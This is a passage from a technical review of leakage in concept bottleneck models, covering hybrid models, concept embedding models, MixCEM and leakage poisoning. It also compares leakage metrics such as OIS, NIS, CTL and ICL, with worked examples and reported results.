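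In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call such solutions reasoning shortcuts and derive conditions under which both the concepts and the label predictor are identifiable. In their experiments, existing models often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

If every image has concept labels and all four combinations occur in the data, the labels rule out the 23 wrong arrangements. Shortcuts can remain if only some images have labels, or if some combinations are missing, as in the dataset of crows and great egrets.

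## Accepting some leakage

The list of concepts can be incomplete even if every score provably measures the right concept. If two bird species differ only in bill shape and nobody annotated bill shape, a model that predicts the species from the named concepts alone has to guess between them. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that researchers should learn to control leakage instead of trying to remove all of it.

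### The cost of removing all leakage

A model without leakage cannot use information about the label that its concept set lacks, so it cannot be more accurate than the best prediction from the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds, citing user studies, that people rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability. If concept sets are normally incomplete, a CBM that people will use has to leak.

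The loss in accuracy can be large. CUB's 112 concepts form 28 groups, such as the possible colours of the wing. Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven randomly chosen groups, with 22 concepts in total. An independently trained CBM using only these concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while an ordinary network reaches about 71%. Models that use larger concept sets from language models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

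Tapli and colleagues try to narrow the gap without a side channel. They train a linear classifier directly on the image vectors, then train the CBM's label predictor to imitate that classifier's outputs. This can help the predictor make better use of the concept scores, but it cannot add information that the scores lack. If accuracy rises above what the true concepts allow, the scores must contain leaked information.

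### Two designs that leak on purpose

A hybrid CBM passes unlabelled units to the label predictor alongside the concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues added one such unit to a model, and Espinosa Zarlenga tested versions with up to 500.

A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a vector instead of a single number. For concept i, the encoder computes two vectors from the image, cᵢ⁺(x) for "present" and cᵢ⁻(x) for "absent", and a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

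ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ · cᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − p̂ᵢ) · cᵢ⁻(x)

A user corrects the concept by setting p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors.

Correcting a score in a soft CBM erases any extra information in its decimals. In a CEM, the vector for "present" can differ between a crow and a raven, so the information about the species remains after the correction. Correction also leaves the additional units of a hybrid CBM unchanged.

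With 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that CEMs and small hybrid CBMs benefited from corrections about as much as the independently trained CBM, or more, but corrections did not improve the accuracy of hybrid CBMs with 500 additional units or of CEMs trained without simulated corrections. The successful CEMs were trained with simulated corrections, in which each concept's probability had a 25% chance of being replaced by its true value. With all 112 concepts, every leaky model improved with corrections, though the CEM trained without simulated corrections improved very little.

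### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and leaves the named concepts in control of their own part of the prediction. The definition splits each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. With R for all the residuals together and the subscript −i for every concept except i, there are two conditions:

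- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residuals contain all the information about the label that the true concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Once we know everything else in the bottleneck, C̄ᵢ tells us as much about the label as the true concept does once we know the other true concepts.

Sufficiency alone is easy to satisfy, because a residual that copied the whole photograph would be sufficient. Localisation is meant to exclude such a residual. If the residual already shows that the wings are black, the score for "black wings" adds no information, and the left side of the second condition is too small.

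The second condition can reject a good residual and accept a bad one. Suppose the label is "yes" when a bird's wings and bill are both black or both not black. Each is black half the time, independently of the other, and only "black wings" is on the concept list. The ideal residual contains the bill colour. Given the bill colour, the wing score determines the label, which is one bit of information. But the true wing colour alone gives no information about the label, so the right side of the condition is zero and the ideal residual fails. A residual that contains the finished label passes both conditions, even though correcting the wings would have no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that benign leakage does not ensure that corrections work, but describes it as necessary for a model that is both accurate and correctable. This example shows that it is not strictly necessary.

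### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It replaces all predicted concepts with their true values, leaves the residuals as they are, and penalises wrong labels:

L_int = average of −log p( y | C, R )

If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach for a given encoder is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

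where H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. This quantity depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C), and the highest possible value of I(Y;R|C) is I(Y;X|C). Minimising the loss is therefore equivalent to maximising sufficiency.

The proof does not cover localisation. It assumes that a correction inserts the true concepts and leaves the residuals unchanged, but the residuals may still repeat information in the concepts. For example, a residual that contains the full label brings the loss to zero.

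For localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions first. During these training steps, the label predictor already receives the true wing colour, so the encoder would have to learn something extra to encode the wings again in the residual. Training should therefore favour a solution in which the residual contains only the missing information. He presents this as a hypothesis about how networks learn.

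One experiment partly supports the claim that L_int localises concepts in their assigned units. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss, chose 22 units, and overwrote them with the true concepts whenever he calculated L_int. Correcting these units then improved label accuracy, and the units had learned to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. So L_int alone can make a unit learn its assigned concept. But localisation also requires that the other units do not duplicate the concept, which the AUC of the assigned unit doesn't measure.

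The result on another dataset, SUN, suggests that the simple solution is not always the best. It has 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 images of each, so a side channel can memorise the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the side channel's units during training to make the label predictor rely on the concepts.

### The test with 22 concepts

The main comparison is between a hybrid CBM with 500 additional units, trained with L_int, and an independently trained CBM. Both have linear label predictors, so one can list the five units with the heaviest weights for each species in each model and count how many appear in both lists. The last figure in the table compares two independently trained models that started from different random values.

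| Measure | Hybrid CBM with L_int | Independently trained CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Shared units among the five heaviest | 4.31 | 4.45 |

The hybrid model was far more accurate, and its concept scores were almost as good. With several concepts corrected, it was also more accurate than the other model with all 22 corrected, so it was still using leaked information. Without L_int, the hybrid model shared only 2.01 of the five heaviest units. Two random choices of five from the 22 concepts would share about 1.1 on average, so an overlap of 4.31 is high. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why we should call one of these models interpretable and not the other.

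These measures show that the additional units did not worsen the concept scores and that the hybrid model still used its concepts, but not how much of a decision comes from the other 500 units.

The concept AUC covers only the 22 labelled units, and the overlap of the heaviest weights doesn't measure the combined effect of many small ones. Suppose all units are independent with a variance of 1, five concepts have a weight of 1, and the 500 additional units each have a weight of 0.1. The concepts and the additional units then contribute equally to the variance of a species' score (5 × 1² = 500 × 0.1² = 5), yet the five heaviest weights all belong to concepts. The additional units also have no fixed scale, so doubling a unit's values and halving its weight would lower its rank without changing any prediction.

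Improvement after corrections does not prove that a model depends on its concepts either. Zabounidis and colleagues' CUB model with an untreated side channel also improved when given correct concepts, yet random concepts barely lowered its accuracy. Testing the hybrid model with random concepts would show whether L_int makes it depend more on its concepts.

### Leakage poisoning

The same property that keeps CEMs accurate after corrections can make corrections fail on images unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* and called it leakage poisoning. Suppose a radiologist receives a noisy X-ray on which the bone spurs are still visible. She can tell the model that they are present, but in a CEM, the vector for "bone spurs present" also depends on the noisy image. The label predictor was not trained on vectors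 like it, so the correction may not help.

They compared clean images with images that contained "salt and pepper" noise, which is random black and white dots. In a plain CBM, accuracy on the noisy images converged to accuracy on the clean ones as users corrected more concepts, because each correction replaces a score with a constant. Once all the scores are constants, the image no longer affects the prediction. In a CEM, accuracy remained much lower on noisy images than on clean ones, even with every concept corrected.

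They state two goals that pull against each other:

- A model should be accurate even if its concept set is incomplete, which requires information to flow around the concepts.
- After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best prediction from those concepts alone, whatever the images look like. This requires corrections to remove harmful information.

**MixCEM.** Their solution gives each concept one fixed vector for "present" and one for "absent", shared by all images, and adds a residual that depends on the image:

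cᵢ⁺(x) = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) · rᵢ⁺(x)

with the same formula for "absent". Here c̄ᵢ⁺ is the fixed vector, rᵢ⁺(x) is the residual, and H(p̂ᵢ) is the uncertainty about the concept in bits. If the model is certain, the residual keeps its full strength, and at a probability of 0.5 it disappears. The idea is that encoders are usually less certain about unfamiliar images, so the leak closes when it is likely to do harm.

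Two more features make the model less dependent on leaked information. One term in its training loss penalises wrong labels predicted from only the true concepts and the fixed vectors. (L_int is similar but also uses the residuals.) Training also switches off residuals at random, and at test time the model averages predictions over 50 such random selections.

On clean images with 22 CUB concepts, MixCEM reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the CEM and 56.5% for a jointly trained plain CBM. On noisy images, users gained much more from correcting MixCEM. The largest improvement was on AwA2 with 9 of its 85 concepts, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report accuracy up to about 48% higher than the CEM's, and 41% higher than that of a CEM variant trained to respond well to corrections. MixCEM was the only leaky model that usually met the second goal. It failed on CIFAR-10 and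 briefly on CelebA, perhaps because the concept labels in both datasets contain many errors.

Before corrections, noise in 5% of the pixels still reduced MixCEM's accuracy on CUB with 22 concepts to 29.7%, and the CEM's to 24.1%. Corrections did not always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on clean images. If the noise also prevents the user from recognising a concept, the user cannot correct it, and the harmful information may remain.

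The residual also shrinks only if the encoder is uncertain. At a predicted probability of 0.95, the residual keeps 71% of its strength. An encoder that has learned to recognise cows by the mountains behind them will confidently predict a cow in a mountain landscape without one, so the residual stays almost fully active even though the prediction is wrong.

In his later paper, Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about changed data and misleading correlations legitimate, but sets them aside as problems of neural networks in general. This is fair for an encoder that mistakes mountains for cows, since an encoder in a model without a side channel can make the same mistake. It is less convincing for leakage poisoning, because once all concepts are corrected, the label prediction of a plain CBM no longer depends on the image, while that of a CEM still does because of leakage.

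### Whether a reader can reconstruct the decision

Another objection applies even if the data never change. If a label predictor uses information outside the concepts, people cannot tell from the concept scores how the model reached its decision.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, separate two properties that the word "interpretable" often covers. A model has functional interpretability if people can follow the step from the bottleneck to the label, for example because it is linear. It has representation interpretability if everything that enters this step has a meaning people understand. If one unnamed unit contains the species and a linear predictor reads it off, the step is easy to follow but the explanation is worthless. The comparison of heaviest weights is mainly about functional interpretability, while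 the objection is about representation interpretability.

Their measure of the second property runs a model twice on each image, once normally and once averaging over the values the side channel takes across the training data. In the second run, the side channel therefore no longer depends on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which both runs give the same label. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test images, they give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%.

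The score also puts a limit on how much accuracy a side channel can add. The two runs can differ in accuracy only on images where they give different labels, so

accuracy with the side channel − accuracy without it ≤ 1 − SIS

If removing the side channel from Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model reduced its accuracy to that of the independently trained CBM, accuracy would fall by 25.7 percentage points. The predicted label would then change for at least a quarter of the birds, and the concepts could not fully explain those predictions, however similar the largest weights are.

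Debot and Marra found that existing models with side channels, when trained only for accuracy, scored low on representation interpretability. They propose a training penalty on the difference between the two runs, which substantially improved these scores and made corrections more effective. The penalty lets developers choose how much accuracy to trade for predictions that rely on the concepts, but it cannot remove the trade-off when the concept set is incomplete.

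A simple label predictor can make the trade-off worse. If a label depends on whether the wings and bill match, a list with both concepts contains all the information needed to predict it. But a linear predictor can be right for at most three of the four combinations, so it needs a side channel to do better. The hybrid model in the CUB test also had a linear predictor, so its additional units may have carried combinations of the named concepts as well as missing concepts.

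Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept set is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. A partial explanation is still useful, and he sees no reason to prefer the less accurate of two partial explanations.

The reply conflates explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's decision. Suppose two species have the same values for all 22 concepts. A model without leakage cannot explain which of the two the bird is, but its decision still follows entirely from the concepts, so a reader can see that there was no basis for choosing between them. The hybrid model will choose correctly more often, but its concept scores do not show why, or even whether the choice had a sound basis.

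### What the models are for

The disagreement is therefore largely about purpose. A doctor who wants the most accurate grade for an X-ray, and wants to tell the model about a bone spur it missed, has good reason to prefer a leaky model that responds to corrections. A hospital that must check whether the grade depends only on the listed signs needs an explanation that covers the whole decision. For the hospital, the additional 26 points of accuracy are a sign that the grade also depends on something else.

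Experiments can test whether leaky models serve the doctor as well as Espinosa Zarlenga expects, though they cannot settle which purpose matters more. The most useful test would be to correct concepts after the correlations between them have changed. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* comes close with TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background is correlated with the species during training but not at test time. When the concept set was incomplete and all available concepts were corrected, MixCEM was more than ten percentage points more accurate than the CEM variant trained for corrections. But, as in the test by Xu and colleagues, changing the background does not change the correlations between concepts.

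It is hard to predict whether a model with leakage or one without it would do better. Suppose the concept list includes "black wings" but not "black bill", the label depends only on the bill, and the two colours agree for 90% of the training birds. A model without leakage learns to infer the bill from the wings. If its wing predictions are corrected, it is right for 90% of birds like those in training, but only 50% once the colours are unrelated. A leaky model whose side channel detects the bill itself would be right every time in both cases. If its side channel instead infers the bill from the wings or the background, accuracy could fall as far as in the model without leakage, or further.

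With generated images, researchers could set these correlations exactly and deliberately withhold a concept. They could then correct the named concepts one by one and repeat each prediction with the side channel averaged out, and again with random concepts. The repeated predictions would show whether a leaky model's accuracy depended on the corrected concepts.

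## Whether leakage can be measured when concepts are correlated

Showing that a change reduces leakage requires measuring leakage before and after it. When concepts are correlated, the measurement depends on a baseline, because even a score without leakage contains information about other concepts. In the earlier example, where wings and bills agree for 90% of the birds, a perfect score for wings contains 0.53 bits of information about the bill. A measure with a baseline of zero would wrongly count this as leakage.

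Many metrics from disentanglement research have this flaw because they are based on the assumption that images come from independent factors. One example is the mutual information gap (MIG). The gap for a concept is the difference in information between the two scores that contain the most information about it, divided by the concept's entropy, which is the uncertainty about the concept in bits. The MIG is the average gap over all concepts and can be at most 1, but perfect scores for wings and bill reach only 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. The statistically independent predictions from the earlier example reach 0.75, although they are right about the bill for only 60% of the birds. Their gap is 1 for the wings and 0.50 for the bill, because the wing score contains 0.53 bits about the bill and the bill score contains 0.03.

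Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore consider such scores unsuitable for CBMs. They add that many require one number per concept, which excludes models that represent a concept as a vector, and that some need a program that can generate images from chosen factors.

### Oracle and niche impurity

Their alternative, the oracle impurity score (OIS), uses the true concepts as the baseline.

1. For every pair of concepts, a small neural network learns to predict the true concept j from the learned score i. Its AUC on new examples is the entry πᵢⱼ(Ĉ) of a table.
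2. Other networks do the same from the true concept i, which gives πᵢⱼ(C).
3. With k concepts, the score compares the two tables:

OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(Ĉ) − π(C)‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the factor 2/k keeps the result between 0 and 1. The networks have one hidden layer of 32 units and are trained on 80% of the test images. CUB has 112 concepts, so it requires more than 12,000 networks.

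Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so the OIS also rises when a score contains less information than its true concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intended this, but it means that inaccurate concepts alone can produce a high OIS.

Their niche impurity score (NIS) detects information spread over several scores. For each concept, it removes every score whose absolute correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, then measures how well a network can predict the concept from the remaining scores. The NIS is the average AUC over all concepts and thresholds from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the remaining scores predict the concepts no better than chance. Unlike the OIS, the NIS does not subtract the AUC that the true concepts would achieve, so it does not correct for correlations between concepts.

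Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both measures on 3,000 artificial examples with five mildly correlated concepts. They gave each concept a "pure" score, a random number between 0.95 and 1 for "yes" and between 0 and 0.05 for "no". They also built "impure" scores in the same ranges, but divided each range into 16 slices and used the slice to encode the other four concepts. Each impure score therefore reveals all five concepts, yet rounds to the same yes or no as the pure one.

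The OIS rose from 4.7% for the pure scores to 22.6% for the impure ones, and the NIS rose from 66.3% to 72.4%. None of the four disentanglement metrics compared changed by more than half a percentage point. MIG probably missed the difference because its estimate sorted the scores into 20 bins. Each bin was about 0.05 wide, so all 16 slices fell into one bin.

The OIS detected the leak but greatly understated it. In these data, one true concept predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58. A network that could read the slices would reach an AUC of 1 for every pair, giving an OIS of about 75%. The helper networks apparently learned only part of the code. The pure scores' OIS of 4.7% must be estimation error, since those scores contain nothing extra. Their NIS of 66.3% is above 50% mostly because the concepts are correlated.

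### Concept-task and inter-concept leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues measure information directly instead of training networks to find it. Their concept-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y) )

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label. The inter-concept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)·H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)·H(Cⱼ)) )

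A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. Parisini and colleagues set negative differences to zero because they regard them as a sign of poorly learned concepts, not of leakage.

They estimate these quantities with the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger method. For each test example, it finds the three nearest neighbours using both variables together, then counts how many examples are at least that close in each variable alone. If the variables are strongly related, examples that are close in one are usually close in the other, so the counts stay small and the estimate is high.

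The ICL compares two learned scores, but inter-concept leakage, as defined at the start, is between a learned score and another true concept. If two scores both reflect the brightness of the photograph, their ICL can be positive even when brightness carries no information about either concept. The entropy of a soft score is also awkward to use as a scale, because it grows with the number of decimal places, and its continuous version can be negative. Comparing ICL values is safest between models evaluated with the same estimator on the same number of examples.

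The table shows four measures for the birds whose wings and bill agree 90% of the time, assuming unlimited data and the best possible helper networks. The second row is for the scores constructed earlier, which are uncorrelated even though each reveals both concepts.

| Scores for wings and bill | MIG (higher is better) | OIS | NIS | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes/no scores | 0.47 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
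| Uncorrelated scores that each reveal both concepts | 0 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Independent predictions, bill right for 60% | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0 |

With the correction, the ICL is zero for correct scores, because they share 0.53 bits and so do the true concepts. In the second row, each score completely determines the other, so the first fraction in the formula is 1. Each true concept has an entropy of one bit, so the second fraction is 0.53 and the ICL is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47.

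The OIS is also zero for the correct scores, but it is four times as high for the independent predictions, which leak nothing, as for the scores that reveal everything. A researcher who saw only the OIS could mistake inaccuracy for leakage. The ICL, by contrast, gives the independent predictions a perfect result despite their many errors, so researchers need to read it together with concept accuracy.

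Correlation also lowers the OIS and ICL that complete leakage produces. If wings and bill were unrelated, concept scores that each revealed both concepts would have an OIS of 0.71 and an ICL of 1. When the two concepts agree 90% of the time, equally complete leakage gives only 0.14 and 0.47, because the true concepts already share so much information that leakage can add little more. A lower OIS or ICL on a dataset with more correlated concepts is therefore not evidence that the model leaks less.

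### Agreement with the effect of corrections

To validate their leakage scores, Parisini and colleagues used the effect of correcting every concept as independent evidence of leakage. Their intervention score measures how far a CBM's accuracy, after all its concepts are set to their true values, falls below that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts, which represents the accuracy that should be possible. A large shortfall means that the CBM's label predictor relied on something in the concept scores other than the concepts themselves.

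The test used pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. On Shapes3D, two soft CBMs, trained with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, predicted all concepts and labels correctly. After full correction, the first model had no shortfall and the second fell short by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL distinguished the models in this pair and in two others, but the OIS did not because its margins of error were too wide. CTL and ICL were also close to zero for independently trained hard CBMs, whether or not the concepts were correlated. The OIS was about the same for those models as for models with substantial leakage.

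The next table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the intervention score across many soft CBMs. The tabular data have three concepts, and HAM10K contains images of skin lesions.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Tabular, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
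| dSprites, correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, independent | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Parisini and colleagues' CTL score systematically outperforms the OIS, but their ICL score does so less consistently than they conclude. ICL did slightly worse than the OIS on three of the eight datasets, and three of its correlations were not statistically significant. All three measures also agreed less with the intervention score when the concepts were more strongly correlated. Subtracting a baseline removes the obvious error, but leakage is still harder to measure in the datasets where the correction matters most.

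The intervention score is itself an imperfect standard. Parisini and colleagues say that a large shortfall proves leakage, but a small one does not rule it out. This is especially true of concept embedding models (CEMs), where leaked information remains after a concept is corrected.

The new scores also have a limitation for CEMs. The error in a mutual information estimate depends on how many numbers the variable contains, so the value for a true yes/no concept cannot be subtracted from the value for a vector of 16 numbers. For CEMs, Parisini and colleagues report the information in each vector without a baseline. They found that vectors contained more information about other concepts as training put more weight on concept accuracy, and they count this as inter-concept leakage. That is right if the concepts are independent, but if they are correlated, part of the increase is legitimate, because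 a vector that represents "black wings" more accurately must also predict the bill better.

For ordinary CBMs, the scores support several suspected causes of leakage. Removing concepts to make the set incomplete increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear label predictor for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero, and on one dataset leakage rose again when λ became very large.

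### Information beyond all the concepts together

CTL is computed for one score at a time, so it counts label information as excess even if another named concept supplies it. Suppose the label is whether the bill is black. The true wing colour gives 0.53 bits about this label, and a wing score that also reveals the bill colour gives 1 bit, so its CTL is 0.47. Makonnen and colleagues' measure, I(Y;Ĉ|C), is zero here because the true bill colour already determines the label. CTL is better for someone who wants to read the wing score alone, while the conditional measure shows whether the model as a whole receives information that the concept list lacks.

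Makonnen and colleagues calculate it as a difference between two uncertainties:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

One classifier learns to predict the label from the true concepts, and another from the true concepts and the scores together. For each classifier, the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label, estimates how uncertain the label is given that classifier's inputs. This estimate requires accurate probabilities, so the method first adjusts the classifiers' confidence.

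Each classifier's expected loss on new data exceeds the true uncertainty unless the classifier is perfect, so

estimate = true leakage + excess loss without the scores − excess loss with the scores

The estimate can be negative, although true leakage cannot, if the classifier with the scores overfits because it has more inputs. The estimate can also be positive for a model that leaks nothing, if the classifier without the scores fails to learn how the concepts combine.

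The tests used simulated data with 50 or 200 concepts and a five-class label. Some of the simulated features determined the concepts, and the rest entered the scores and the label as leakage. The leakage estimate should fall as features are moved from the second group to the first, and it did in nearly all settings. Gradient-boosted trees were the most reliable classifier, while random forests often gave negative estimates. The estimate also fell as λ rose in soft CBMs trained on simulated data.

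This supports using the measure to rank models, but the test checked only the direction of change, not whether the number of bits was right. Makonnen and colleagues also used no real data and did not vary how strongly the concepts were correlated. They suggest dividing the result by I(Y;X|C) to show what share of the missing information leaks.

Debole and colleagues (2025, with a journal version in 2026) instead measure the gap in label accuracy between predicted and true concepts when the predictor receives only concepts that are weakly relevant to the label. True concepts of this kind allow little more than guessing, so a clear advantage for the predicted ones suggests leakage. In the digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, an extreme case, the gap was 19 points.

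Correlation between concepts does not distort this gap much, because the accuracy used for comparison already reflects whatever a true concept reveals through its correlation with others. But the gap misses information that changes a probability without changing the best guess. For example, if a score raises the probability of the correct species from 60% to 90%, accuracy stays the same. The gap also does not measure leakage in the most relevant concepts, which usually matter most to a user.

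### A low score for a bypassed bottleneck

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces synthetic benchmarks in which the rule that connects concepts to labels is known. In one benchmark, models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The researchers trained four models on a concept list that an annotator might write after seeing a limited sample. The list named six foot shapes, but the test robots had ten.

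Skirzyński and colleagues calculated CTL and ICL for one training run of each model. In a separate test over ten runs, they "corrected" concepts by replacing the model's probabilities with its own yes/no answers. If a model gave "pointy feet" a probability of 0.8, they entered "yes" as though a user had confirmed it. No concept changes its yes/no value, so a loss of accuracy means the model was using something other than those values. The last column gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots whose concepts they corrected. The probabilistic CBM represents each concept by a random vector.

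| Model | CTL | ICL | Change after inserting its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based model has by far the least leakage when judged only by CTL and ICL, because it bypasses the bottleneck. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the label from the image until a user corrects a concept, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information.

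In the ordinary CBM the reverse holds, since its scores contain some excess information about the label but inserting its own answers changed nothing. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values and apparently receives only yes-or-no values, so it cannot use the excess. CTL measures the information in the scores, whether or not the model uses it.

The test that uses a model's own answers compares the model with itself, so it needs no baseline for correlated concepts. It also needs no concept labels. However, it removes genuine uncertainty as well as leaked information. Skirzyński and colleagues applied it to robots whose predicted label was likely to change, so the effect across all robots would be smaller.

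In a further experiment, classifiers used the CEM's vectors to tell whether robots with unfamiliar feet had pointy or flat feet. A simple classifier trained on such robots was 99% accurate, while one trained only on robots with familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate, depending on the training run. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar feet could not use reliably.

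### What low scores leave open

A concept can have a low leakage score and still have the wrong meaning. In the dataset of crows and great egrets, the encoder that predicts "black wings" from the bill gets a perfect score on the OIS, CTL, ICL and the conditional measure.

CTL and ICL can also both be zero even when several scores together reveal the label. Suppose two scores each deviate slightly from their concept's usual value, up or down with equal probability. The deviations go in the same direction for crows and in opposite directions for ravens. Neither score alone reveals anything extra about the species, and the deviations are independent across the data, but together they determine the species. The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues would detect this if its classifier learned the pattern.

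A low leakage score on familiar data also doesn't predict how a model will behave after the correlations change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained one CBM on ordinary dSprites images and another on a version in which 75% of the images had a background colour that matched the label. On ordinary test images, both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the second was much worse at predicting the label and had higher impurity scores. The impurity was visible because the test images lacked the misleading backgrounds.

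### Tests that would support a claim of less leakage

No single measure covers all of these cases, so a convincing claim needs several:

1. **CTL and ICL for each concept, over several training runs.** Artificial scores that contain only the true concepts, like the pure scores of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, should go through the same estimator to show how much of the result is estimation error. Concept accuracy should not fall, because a noisier score can appear to leak less.
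2. **An estimate of I(Y;Ĉ|C).** This covers information that only several scores reveal together. Researchers should repeat it with different classifiers, since a weak one can hide leakage or create the appearance of it.
3. **A check that the label depends on the concepts.** Suitable tests are the random concepts of Zabounidis and colleagues and, for a model with a side channel, the independence score of Debot and Marra. Replacing the scores with the model's own yes/no answers should hardly change accuracy.
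4. **Concept accuracy and corrections on data with different correlations.** In the robot benchmark, researchers can choose how often each combination of body parts appears, and so compare the same models with independent and with strongly correlated concepts.
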